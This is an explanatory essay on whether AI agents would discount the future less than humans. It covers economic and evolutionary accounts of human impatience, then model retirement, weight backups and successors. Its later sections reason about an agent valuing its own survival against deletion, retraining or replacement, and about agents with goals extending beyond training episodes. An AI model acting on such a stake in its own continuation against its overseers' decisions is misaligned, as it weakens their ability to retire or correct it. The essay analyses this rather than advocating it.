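# Whether AI agents would be more patient than humans, and why

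## What patience means and how it is measured

Patience is the willingness, seen in people's choices, to give up something now for more later. Economists study it as part of intertemporal choice, which covers decisions whose costs and benefits fall at different times, and they have long connected it with wealth. The Scottish economist John Rae argued in 1834 that some nations are richer than others partly because their people have a stronger "effective desire of accumulation", as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002). The saving rate, the share of income that people reinvest rather than spend, reflects this desire. AI systems that act on people's behalf might wait more readily than humans do, and if so, they might also accumulate capital and influence faster.

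Suppose a woman and an AI agent that manages a small account for its owner are each offered $50 today or $80 in 60 days, and both take the $50. The woman may doubt that anyone will pay her in two months, or she may want to spend the money tonight even though she resolved last month to save. The agent may have learned from human writing that people usually take the early money, its owner may be closing the account on Friday, or it may have got the arithmetic wrong. We can't identify the reason from the choice alone, and asking doesn't help much. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) offered language models 20 cents in four weeks or a shrinking sum in one week. One reply explained the switch to the later payment by referring to how "humans tend to value" rewards, and another cited a theory from behavioural economics.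 Both replies explain how people choose, so they are weak evidence of what produced the models' answers.

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, nowadays usually a large language model with access to tools. Its weights are the stored numbers that make up the model, and an instance is one running copy. Many instances can run from the same weights at once, and an instance can end within minutes while the weights remain stored for years. Developers produce the weights by training, in which the model acts, a person or a program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers. An episode is the stretch of activity that receives a score. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its successor is the newer model that takes over its work. A human who waits for the $80 also collects it, but the AI instance that turned down the $50 will probably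 be gone on day 60, and it is not obvious whether the weights, a successor or the principal should count as collecting the money.

### Discount rates and discount functions

A discount function, D(t), gives the present value of one unit of benefit that arrives after a delay t. The discount rate is the percentage by which that value falls for each year (or other unit) of delay. The discount factor is the fraction that remains, so a rate of 4% a year means a factor of 0.96. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the discount factor is called gamma. It is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner multiplies a reward by it once for each step of delay. Rewards still carry much weight up to roughly 1/(1 − gamma) steps ahead, a number called the effective horizon. A gamma of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps.

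The exponential form is D(t) = exp(−ρt), with a constant rate ρ. Paul Samuelson proposed a model of this type in 1937, and economists adopted it widely, although he himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave that way. The form is convenient because it is time-consistent, meaning that someone who discounts this way keeps to their earlier plan when nothing but the date has changed. If two dates are separated by a gap g, a benefit on the later date has exp(−ρg) times the weight of the same benefit on the earlier one. This ratio is the same from any earlier moment, so the ranking cannot change as the dates come closer. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) add in *Measuring Time Preferences* that the exponential is the only time-consistent discount function among those that depend only on the length of the delay.

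Hyperbolic discounting is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones. Its simplest form is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt). If k is 0.013 per day, about the figure that Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) give for human controls in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, the discount rate starts at 1.3% a day and falls to about 0.23% a day for benefits a year off. A payment of $80 in 60 days is then worth 80/1.78, or about $44.90, so a person who discounts this way prefers $50 now. If both payments are delayed by a year, to 365 and 425 days, the $50 is worth about $8.70 and the $80 about $12.30, so the same person plans to wait for the $80. About 23 days before the $50 falls due, the person's preference switches back to the $50.

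A third discount function captures present bias, the extra weight given to immediate rewards beyond steady discounting. Economists set D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βδ^t for every later t, with β below 1. All delayed rewards are multiplied by the same β, in addition to being discounted exponentially by δ. The table applies the three functions to the $50 and the $80. The exponential rate is only an illustration, while the β and δ values are estimates reported by Cohen and colleagues, based on American households' saving and borrowing.

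| Discount function | $50 today or $80 in 60 days | The same offer, a year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, ρ = 0.01 per day | $50.00 against $43.90 | $1.30 against $1.14 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.013 per day | $50.00 against $44.94 | $8.70 against $12.26 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.5, δ = 0.96 per year | $50.00 against $39.73 | $24.00 against $38.14 |

The exponential discounter in the table is very impatient, far more so over a year than the other two, but it never reverses a choice. An AI agent could likewise be impatient without being inconsistent, or the reverse.

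### Five causes of impatient behaviour

Time preference, in the strict sense, is how much less an agent values an outcome only because it comes later. Frederick and colleagues distinguish it from "time discounting", which they use to cover every reason for caring less about a future consequence. Someone with a pure time preference would choose a smaller pleasure today over a larger one next year even if both were certain. An AI agent can show a more extreme version of the same behaviour if its goal covers only outcomes before a certain date. If an agent wants only a good score in the current episode, money that arrives after the episode is worth nothing to it. An agent with a beyond-episode goal, one that concerns what happens after the training episode has ended, could have a use for that money.

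An agent's choice also depends on its chance of surviving to collect. Even an agent with no time preference should take the $50 if it puts its chance of being there on day 60 below 62.5%, because 62.5% of $80 is $50. The hazard rate is the chance per year of an event that ends an agent's ability to benefit from waiting. For an AI agent, the event might be deletion, or retraining that replaces its goals. With a constant hazard rate h, the probability of lasting until time t is exp(−ht), which has the same form as the exponential discount function. An agent that may not survive and an agent that cares less about the future can therefore make the same choices. Rae saw this effect in people, writing that "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals" and observing that Europeans who spent freely in the West Indies lived economically once they moved somewhere healthier.

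Poor foresight makes people neglect later benefits that they would care about if they pictured them properly. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk thought that humans systematically underestimate their future wants, some of which "never come to mind at all". In language models, poor foresight can also look like patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline one to five years away that only the six-month option could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended heavily on the order of the options. A test that counted late choices would have scored those ten-year answers as patient. Leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the six-month option, the coherent answer, in 95 to 100% of cases, though the smaller Claude models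 did so using a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

Weak self-control is a failure to do what one had judged best. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen that Cohen and colleagues describe, participants chose a snack a week ahead and then, without warning, were allowed to choose again when it was time to eat. They picked unhealthy snacks 51% of the time in advance and 83% of the time on the spot. People who know they have weak self-control sometimes look for a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it difficult or impossible to abandon their own plan, such as deleting a video game from their phone. A steady exponential discounter, however impatient, doesn't need one, because they won't later want to abandon their plan.

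Finally, competition can make waiting a worse choice. If a competitor will take the $80 before day 60, or will spend the two months shutting the agent out of the market, even a perfectly patient agent does better with $50 now. This risk can be modeled as another hazard rate, but its size depends on what rivals decide, and they may be hurrying because they expect the agent to hurry. An enforceable agreement could make all of them wait longer without changing what any of them wants.

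### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. One choice gives only a bound on the discount rate k, so they ask for many. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) describes the Kirby task, in which participants make 27 choices, such as $80 today or $85 in 157 days. Under the hyperbolic formula, anyone who takes the $80 has a k above roughly 0.0004 per day, and the full set of answers narrows k down. In a matching task, participants instead name the later sum that would be as good as $100 today.

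Measured discount rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Frederick and colleagues report an experiment in which people named the amount in thirty years that would be as good as $100 today. The median answer was $10,000, which implies a discount rate of about 17% a year. When the question was what amount today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50, which implies a rate of a little over 2% a year.

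People's choices also reflect doubt about whether they will be paid. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma let one group choose between 100 florins at once and 110 florins in a month, and 82% took the immediate money. A second group chose between a 50% chance of 100 florins at once and a 50% chance of 110 florins in a month, and only 39% chose the earlier option. Many in the first group probably chose the immediate money for its certainty rather than its speed. Frederick and colleagues suspect that, after controlling for this and similar confounds, many choices would imply much lower rates of time preference, "possibly even zero".

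Another drawback of money is that people can invest it or borrow against it. Even a patient person should choose $100 now over $200 in ten years if they expect to earn more than about 7.2% a year, because they can invest the $100 and expect to end up with more than $200. In theory, a person who could borrow and save freely would answer every such question using the market interest rate, and the answers would contain no information about time preference. Few people are that calculating, but the date of a payment is still a poor guide to when someone benefits from it. In one experiment in Cohen and colleagues' review, more than half of those who chose a smaller cheque immediately over a larger one two weeks later then took more than two weeks to cash it. Experiments with food or tedious work measure time preference more directly, and they tend to show steeper discounting than experiments with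 money.

These problems also apply to AI agents, and the investment problem probably applies more strongly. An agent that manages a portfolio well should take early money whenever it can earn more than the offered rate by investing it, so a series of early choices might come from an excellent long-term investor. It is also unclear whether language models have stable preferences to measure. In tests with delayed rewards, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models did not show the expected pattern of choosing the later option more often when the premium for waiting was larger. A researcher can still fit a discount rate, k, to such answers, but it may not carry over to the next set of questions.

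### Patience and the length of tasks

Reports on AI progress often give a "time horizon" in hours, which measures a model's ability rather than how far ahead it looks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by the time a human expert needs for a task. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert ten hours, however long the model itself takes. The hours indicate difficulty, but the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps.

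Time horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. METR (2026) put those for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software, in part because models at the time had poor vision, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Poor vision lowers a model's time horizon but is unrelated to its willingness to wait. By November 2026, the length of tasks that models could finish was still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though results were weaker on work that required judgment.

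Foresight requires a similar kind of judgment, so an agent that cannot plan a long project will also handle a long investment badly. But being good at planning does not make an agent willing to wait. An agent can work for days on a piece of software without caring about next year, and one that does care about the next century could still plan for it badly.

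## Why humans discount the future

### How steeply people discount

A typical adult in an experiment values $100 promised for next year at about $75 today, a discount rate of 33% a year. *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) reached this figure by pooling 927 estimates from 56 published studies. The estimates range from −40% to 1,370% a year, with a mean of 80% and a median of 37%. The negative rates often come from questions about losses, where some people would rather pay a fine or get an illness over with now.

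The average discount rate drops from 80% to 33% once Matousek and colleagues correct for selective reporting. A noisy experiment will sometimes produce a rate that is far too low and sometimes one that is far too high. Researchers tend to leave out negative rates because they are clearly wrong, but they can explain a rate of 200% by assuming that the students they tested were impatient. This raises the published average, especially among the least precise estimates, which is the pattern in the data. Most of the corrections gave between 15% and 34%, though one gave 63%. The pattern could also arise without selective reporting. Many experiments never offer a choice that could reveal a negative rate, and experimenters who expect low rates may design their questions to measure low rates more precisely. The true average may therefore be higher than 33%.

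Measured discount rates are also higher in laboratories than in the field, higher among students than in mixed samples, and higher for health than for money. They do not differ systematically between real and hypothetical rewards. This makes it easier to compare people with language models, whose payments are nearly always hypothetical.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that economists who fit models to whole economies use much lower discount rates, around 5% a year. It suggests that individual time preferences may not combine in any simple way. One possible reason is that patient people save more, and so own more of the capital whose returns those models have to match.

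The Kirby questionnaire gives far higher rates. Its questions differ in their break-even k, the discount rate at which the two payments are equally good. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors* includes a choice between $25 now and $60 in 14 days. The break-even k for that choice is 0.10 per day, so only a very impatient person takes the $25. A participant's score is the geometric midpoint of the two neighbouring break-even values between which they switch from waiting to not waiting. Scores run from 0.00016 to 0.25.

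Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, gave 56 heroin addicts and 60 people of similar age who did not use drugs choices between a smaller sum immediately and a larger one later. The immediate sums were between $11 and $80, the delays ran from a week to six months, and each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving one of the rewards they had chosen. On average, the addicts' discount rates were twice those of the controls. The controls' discount rate (k), about 0.013 per day, is the benchmark that Rios-Sialer and colleagues use for ordinary adults.

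Other groups of healthy adults have scored differently. *Decision-Making Under Risk and Uncertainty by Substance Abusers and Healthy Controls* reports a k of 0.015 for its controls, and *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine* reports a mean of 0.045, raised by a few people with very high scores. There is also some doubt about how well k measures patience. In *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?*, a separate measure of willingness to wait correlated with k at only −0.34. That measure correlated at 0.57 with a simple count of how often people chose the later payment.

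The table converts the main figures to a common scale. The Kirby row applies the formula to a one-year delay, although the questionnaire's longest delay is about six months.

| Measure | Discount rate | Value today of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models of whole economies | 5% a year | $95 |
| Experiments, corrected mean | 33% a year | $75 |
| Experiments, uncorrected mean | 80% a year | $56 |
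| Kirby questionnaire, ordinary adults | k = 0.013 per day | $17 |

These differences are large enough to change which payment someone chooses. Someone who discounts at 33% a year values $80 in 60 days at about $76 and would turn down $50 today to get it. Someone with a k of 0.013 would take the $50, as in the earlier example. A claim that an AI agent is more patient than people therefore means little unless both have answered the same questions.

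Present bias is small when the reward is money. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated a beta of 0.938 for money, which means that any delay takes about 6% off a payment's value. An earlier meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, cited by Matousek and colleagues, put beta between 0.95 and 0.97 for experiments in which people divide a budget between dates. For rewards other than money, Cheung and colleagues estimated a beta of 0.750, a loss of 25%. People's tendency to put off tedious work is stronger than their bias toward early money but weaker than their bias toward things they can consume immediately.

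Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested 13,629 people in 61 countries, rich and poor, and found the same departures from steady discounting throughout. People with lower incomes did not differ significantly from the rest, but choices varied with a country's economic inequality and with people's wider financial circumstances. Some apparent impatience may be a response to not having enough money for the month.

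### The chance of dying first

Like any constant hazard, a steady risk of death has the same effect as exponential discounting. The economist Menahem Yaari showed in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965) that a person with no time preference who has a chance m of dying each year should discount the future at a yearly rate of about m. If the person also has a time preference, the two rates add.

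In recent US life tables, the chance of dying within a year is roughly 0.2% at age 35, 0.5% at 50 and 5% at 80. A 50-year-old who discounted only for the risk of death would value $100 in a year at about $99.50. Mortality alone would produce a 33% discount rate only if a person had a one-in-four chance of dying each year. People face roughly that risk in their mid-nineties, but the participants in these experiments are mostly students and working-age adults.

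Even this small effect can disappear. Yaari also showed that a fair annuity, which pays survivors out of the savings of those who die, earns the market interest rate plus the death rate. A person with no heirs who keeps their savings in annuities therefore has no reason to spend sooner because they might die. Children can have a similar effect. In Growiec and Prettner's model, someone who cares equally about every member of their family line discounts at the death rate plus the risk of human extinction, minus the birth rate. If births just replace deaths, only the extinction risk is left.

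Any agent that can cease to exist should discount the future in the same way. But the risks an AI agent faces are unrelated to the human death rate, and the survival of a copy may offset some of them.

### When the hazard is unknown

A known, constant hazard rate produces exponential discounting, whereas people discount hyperbolically. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998), Peter Sozou showed that the hyperbolic shape follows if the individual does not know the hazard rate. Suppose the individual assigns the possible hazard rates h a probability density of (1/k)exp(−h/k), which has a mean of k. For any particular h, the chance that a reward is still there at time t is exp(−ht). Averaging this over h gives 1/(1 + kt), the simplest hyperbolic discount function.

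The discount rate falls with delay because the average depends more on the low hazards as the delay grows. If the hazard is high, the reward will almost certainly be gone within a year, so waiting a second year barely lowers the chance of collecting it. Nearly all the chance of collecting after two years comes from the cases in which the hazard was low all along.

Ordinary adults would have to be very pessimistic for this account to explain their answers. A k of 0.013 means expecting a hazard of 1.3% a day and only a 17% chance that a promised payment survives a year. That is absurd as a belief about one's own death, but less absurd as a belief about food that a rival might eat or a promise from a stranger. Our ancestors may have faced many such hazards, and people may still apply the same caution to experimenters.

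Sozou's account also has trouble explaining reversals. In the earlier example, a person with a k of 0.013 planned to take $80 in 425 days over $50 in 365 days, then switched to the $50 as it came close. After a year in which nothing goes wrong, an agent that is merely unsure of the hazard would lower its estimate from 1.3% a day to about 0.23%. The $80 would then be worth about $70 to it, more than the $50, so it would keep to its plan. People who reverse are either not learning in this way or treating each new offer as if it carried a new, unknown hazard.

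This cause is easy to imagine in an AI agent. A newly deployed agent might not know whether its operator will keep it running for a week or five years. It should discount steeply at first and grow more patient with each month it keeps running, if it keeps a record of those months.

### Children and ageing

Natural selection might have built a time preference into people directly. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, asked what rate it would favour. Imagine a gene variant that makes a mother give up a small improvement in her own chance of survival so that her daughter gets a larger one, at the same age, a generation later. The daughter has only a half chance of carrying the variant, so the variant breaks even when her gain is twice her mother's loss. If T is the length of a generation and i the yearly discount rate, this means

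exp(iT) = 2, so i = ln 2 / T.

Rogers takes T to be 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, which gives a rate of 2.4% a year. The rate is the same over two generations, because a grandchild has a one-in-four chance of carrying the variant, so the break-even gain is four times the loss over twice the time. Population growth would add to the rate, but Rogers assumes it was close to zero for most of human history. He then argues that long-term interest rates should settle near this figure, at about 2% after inflation, and finds that they roughly do.

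The derivation depends on the benefit going to a child. In most experiments, people choose between payments to themselves, weeks or months apart, so the factor of two drops out because everyone is fully related to themselves. Discounting in Rogers's model then comes only from ageing. A better chance of survival does more to spread a person's genes when they still have most of their children ahead of them, so the young have an evolutionary reason to want benefits early. Using fertility records from 19th-century Utah, Rogers calculated that a 20-year-old woman should discount at 5.9% a year for the first five years, 5.0% for the next five, 1.2% from age 30 to 35, and 0.7% from 35 to 40. A benefit that arrives when she is 40 should therefore count for about half as much as one today.

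The objection that ageing, rather than kinship, explains discounting is largely right for choices within one lifetime, and Rogers attributes the differences in patience between ages to declining fertility. Kinship matters for delays of more than 50 years, where his discount rates settle at around 2%. Sozou and Robert Seymour base their account in *Augmented discounting* (2003) mainly on ageing, and in it patience peaks in middle age. Rogers predicts that young adults will be less patient than their elders.

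He also found that changing life expectancy at birth from 20 years to 80 hardly alters the evolved rates, because a population with high mortality must also have high fertility to avoid dying out, and the two effects nearly cancel. The rates vary a great deal with age, but this doesn't cause preference reversals. They depend on how old the woman will be when the benefit arrives, not on how long she must wait, so the relative weight of two future dates stays the same as they approach. Discounting has to be exponential to be time-consistent only when it depends solely on the length of the delay, and here it depends on age.

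An AI agent has no fertile years to run out, and a copy of its weights is identical to the original. Rogers notes that the ln 2 term disappears if offspring are genetically identical to their parents, so even selection among AI agents that copy themselves would not produce this time preference. This preference can't explain much of the impatience measured in humans either. Rates of 2% to 6% a year are in line with models of whole economies, but they leave most of the 33% found in experiments unexplained.

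### Seeing the future dimly

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, turn Böhm-Bawerk's point about poor foresight into a model. Their agent has no time preference. It judges an event at time t by running a mental simulation, which produces a signal s equal to the event's true value u plus random noise. The variance of the noise is σ²t, so it is zero for immediate events and grows in proportion to the delay.

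The agent also knows from experience what events of this kind are usually like. Their values have an average μ and a variance v. A rational agent with a noisy signal and some background knowledge should combine them, relying less on the signal as it gets noisier. Its best estimate is

μ + D(t)(s − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/v.

If such events are worth nothing on average (μ = 0), the estimate is D(t) times the signal. The agent therefore chooses as if it discounted future values by the hyperbolic function D(t), even though it has no time preference. An economist who fitted a standard discounting model to its choices would recover D(t) and mistake it for a time preference.

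It would not take much noise to match how ordinary adults answer the Kirby questionnaire. α would have to be 0.013 per day, which means that the noise in picturing an event 77 days away would be as large as the natural variation between such events. That much noise seems believable when someone is estimating what an extra $80 will be worth to them in two or three months.

Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Swerving would lower her utility by 2 now, and hitting the hole would lower it by 4 later, so she ought to swerve. But potholes usually lower it by only about 1, and this one is hard to see, so her average estimate of the loss is 1.3 and she drives on. Her decision is sensible given her poor information, though an observer who knew how deep the hole was might call her short-sighted or lazy.

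The estimate moves towards the average for events of that kind, which need not be zero. If such events are usually good, a distant one that is worse than usual will look better than it is, and more so the further away it is. An AI agent that had learned to expect high returns from long projects might therefore be too willing to wait for a mediocre one.

These agents reverse their choices because the nearer reward becomes clear to them first, but they have no self-control problem. They would never pay for a commitment device, since they expect to know more later and want to be free to act on it. Gabaix and Laibson point out that people in experiments show only a weak desire for commitment and will pay little or nothing for it. This is consistent with their behaving like these agents, but people who do not realise that they lack self-control would also refuse to pay.

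### Better forecasters look more patient

If people look impatient because they foresee the future poorly, better foresight should make them look more patient. In the model, an agent that averages n independent simulations divides its noise variance by n. Running ten simulations instead of one would lower α from 0.013 to 0.0013. The agent would then value $80 in 60 days at about $74 rather than $45, so it would be more willing to wait even though its goals had not changed.

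Much of the human evidence that Gabaix and Laibson collect supports this explanation. People with higher IQ scores have lower discount rates, and drinking less alcohol makes people more patient. The IQ correlations are weak support, since clever people may also be better at seeing that they could borrow or invest, and patient children may do better on tests because they studied more. Experiments that change how well people can think about the future are more persuasive. In one by Imas and colleagues, some participants had to decide immediately how to split a tedious task between now and later, while others had an hour to decide. The second group chose more patiently, by 16 percentage points on the measured rate. In another, Liebman and Luttmer taught older workers how their pensions would grow if they delayed retirement. A year later, the share still working was four percentage points higher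 than among workers who hadn't been taught this.

When monkeys made an abstract choice on a computer screen between a reward soon and a larger one later, their choices implied a discount rate of 10% per second. The same monkeys showed very little discounting when Blanchard and Hayden gave them an on-screen foraging task with the same timing. A real time preference should have appeared in both tasks. In humans, too, a person's patience in one kind of decision correlates only weakly with their patience in another.

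Other experiments suggest that some hyperbolic choices have nothing to do with time. In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea asked people to value delayed payments, and then to value "mirrors" of them that involved no delay. In a mirror, the payment shrinks by a fixed percentage at each step and the participant immediately receives what is left, so the correct valuation falls exponentially with the number of steps. Participants valued the mirrors nearly as hyperbolically as the delayed payments. They reacted too little to additional steps, just as they react too little to additional months. The pattern was stronger among people who were unsure of their answers or gave inconsistent ones, and it grew when the researchers made the problems harder.

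Gabaix and Laibson's agent has trouble forecasting the future, while the people in the mirror task had trouble with arithmetic. Both imply that a more capable agent would discount at a steadier rate, but they differ on how impatient it would be. Removing arithmetic errors makes choices more consistent but may leave the agent just as impatient on average, whereas removing forecast noise brings the agent closer to its actual time preference, whatever that is.

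There are two reasons to be careful about expecting patience from AI agents on these grounds. First, an AI can easily run a thousand simulations, but if they all come from the same model, they will share its mistakes, and averaging won't remove them. Second, the agent in the discounting model looks impatient because it knows how unreliable its forecasts are. An agent that treated its signals as exact would have a D(t) of 1 and appear perfectly patient, but it would tie up its owner's money in distant projects it had badly misjudged.

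### Which causes an AI agent would share

Language models have no bodies and no children who share half their genes, so they lack both the hunger that makes people change their minds about snacks and the evolved reasons to want things while young. They could still learn to discount the future from their training text, most of which was written by people who discount steeply. A model that learns to predict this text will learn that a character who is short of cash takes $50 now instead of waiting for more. The text also contains plenty of advice about saving, which usually recommends more patience than the people giving it show. Whether a model answers like the character or the adviser may depend on how someone phrases the question. It may also repeat people's mistakes with compound interest if it answers from habit instead of calculating.

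No agent design can completely remove hazard and poor foresight, unlike the other reasons for discounting. Any agent might lose a reward while it waits, and any agent can predict next week better than next decade. How much this matters depends on the agent's circumstances and the task. For example, a trading agent might forecast the next two months far better than its owner, but the 2040s no better. It would then look much more patient than its owner about money due in 60 days, but about as patient when choosing a pension.

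## Survival through backups, copies and successors

### What has to survive

The hazard rate of an AI agent depends on what has to survive until the reward arrives. In the earlier choice between $50 today and $80 in 60 days, the instance that decides to wait will probably be gone before the money arrives. The weights will probably still exist, but they do nothing unless someone runs them, and the owner may have switched to a newer model. The goal may survive in that newer model or in the owner's plans, even if nothing else about the agent does.

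Which of these matters depends on what the agent cares about. If it wants its owner to have more money, the $80 will reach the owner's account whether or not the agent is around, so only the owner and the account have to last. If it wants to spend the money itself, an instance has to be running on day 60. Many goals fall in between, because somebody has to keep working towards them, but not necessarily the same agent. For example, a portfolio needs a manager for as long as it exists, so an agent that cares about the portfolio has reason to care who that manager will be.

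### Backups and common causes of loss

A model's weights do not age, which is the main reason to think of AI agents as effectively immortal. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that a model trained in 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did at release. A person's yearly risk of death rises about 25-fold between the ages of 35 and 80, whereas a file's risk of being lost does not rise with age if someone keeps moving it to new hardware. A model can also be stored in several places and run on thousands of machines at once.

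Suppose a developer keeps five copies of a model's weights, and each has an independent 30% chance of being lost in a given year. The chance of losing all five that year is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, about the same as a 40-year-old's risk of dying. So even very unreliable storage can keep the yearly risk of losing the model as low as a middle-aged person's risk of death, as long as somebody replaces the lost copies every year. If nobody does, each copy has only a 17% chance of lasting five years, and the chance that all five are gone by then is about 40%.

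Now add a 5% yearly chance of some event that destroys every copy together. The total risk becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0024 = 0.052,

or 5.2% a year. That is more than twenty times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Keeping ten copies instead of five would make the independent part negligible and still leave the total at 5.0%.

When one company holds every copy of a model, a single event could destroy them all. The company could go bankrupt, a government could order it to delete the model, or it could destroy the weights itself because it thought the model too dangerous to risk a theft. Published weights are much safer from this kind of loss because strangers hold copies that nobody can take back.

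Developers routinely retire models. When a developer retires a model from its service, every instance running there stops, however many there are. Kim (2026) notes in *When the Model Retires* that OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1 and several other models for shutdown on the same day, 23 October 2026.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases, and of those it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. A commentary, *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, judged at the time that this went beyond anything other AI developers had done. The promise removes the risk of casual deletion, but its value depends on how long the company lasts.

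The promise to preserve model weights also leaves open whether anyone will run the models again. An agent that needs to be running to get what it wants, and that puts its chance of revival at 10%, can expect only a tenth of the benefit of waiting, even if storage is perfect. Another commentary, *Model weight preservation*, calls the promise a good precedent but questions how much it directly helps the models. Anthropic hopes to make its past models public again at some point and has started with Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without committing to do the same for every model.

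### How long models stay in service

The main argument against effective immortality is that developers replace their models quickly. The cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, so old models take up capacity that new ones need. The table shows the time from release to the end of ordinary access for some leading models, using retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Google's Gemini documentation.

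| Model | Release | End of access | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | March 2026 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 (due) | 20 |
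| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (due) | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

Developers can withdraw preview models much sooner, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 after less than five months. Zhang and colleagues found that the median model version across many developers stays in service for sixteen months. A human career lasts about 40 years, or thirty times as long. This comparison understates how much work a model does, because thousands of instances can run in parallel. But for waiting, only calendar time matters, because extra instances don't make a bond mature any sooner.

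AI developers usually give notice before they retire a model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for public models and publishes earliest retirement dates, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. It also reserves the right to retire models faster for safety reasons.

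Under these rules, the risk of retirement depends heavily on how far away the payment is. If an agent runs on a Claude model whose retirement has not been announced, and Anthropic keeps to its policy, the model will still be in service on day 60. The risk of retirement then gives the agent no reason to prefer the $50. But if the payment is three years away, the same agent should expect its model to be retired before then.

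Owners often don't react to the warning in time. Kim traced thousands of software changes in which developers moved their applications off retired models, and estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after it. Some of these applications weren't in active use, but many had stopped working. Longer notice helped a great deal. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services, 13% of the moves were late, compared with 89% of the moves away from Anthropic's models. An agent managing an investment therefore has to allow for a gap of some weeks in which nobody manages the investment.

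Models also lose users long before they are retired. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) reports that the time a model's usage stays above half its peak is getting shorter in scientific work. Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A typical leading model there lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. The decline was fastest in programming, and there was no decline in translation.

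These are shares of a market that grew about twelvefold in the same year. The typical leading model that was still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. An agent that cared about its model's market share would see that share collapse, but one that cared about how much work its model did would notice little change until the shutdown. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, so the decline is probably slower among large companies that have built a model into their systems.

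Unlike a person who has died, a withdrawn AI model can sometimes return to use. OpenAI (2026) reports that it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some subscribers asked for more time. The company later scheduled the model's retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, but left it available to software developers.

### What successors carry on

An agent that cares about a goal, rather than about its own model, loses nothing from retirement if its successor pursues the same goal. Let h be the yearly rate of replacement and q the share of the goal that each successor carries on. Then

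effective hazard = h(1 − q).

If replacements arrive at random at a constant rate of h per year, and each one multiplies what is left of the goal by q, the average fraction left after t years is exp(−h(1 − q)t). This is also the probability of surviving a constant hazard of h(1 − q) for t years. The result is the same whether each successor keeps 90% of the goal or has a 90% chance of keeping all of it.

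A median service life of sixteen months corresponds to a yearly chance of replacement of about 40%. Some owners switch earlier, so 50% is a reasonable round figure, which gives a yearly hazard of h = 0.69. If successors carry on none of the agent's goal, an outcome ten years away should get only 0.1% of the weight of one today. If they carry on 90% of it (q = 0.9), the effective hazard drops to 0.069 and the weight rises to 50%. That hazard is still nearly thirty times a 40-year-old's risk of death, which is about 0.25% a year. The agent would match the 40-year-old only if each successor carried on 99.6% of the goal.

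The next table applies each hazard to the choice between $50 today and $80 in 60 days. It treats the hazards as constant, which ignores notice periods, and assumes no other reason to discount. The figure for stored weights comes from the example of five copies with a 5% common cause.

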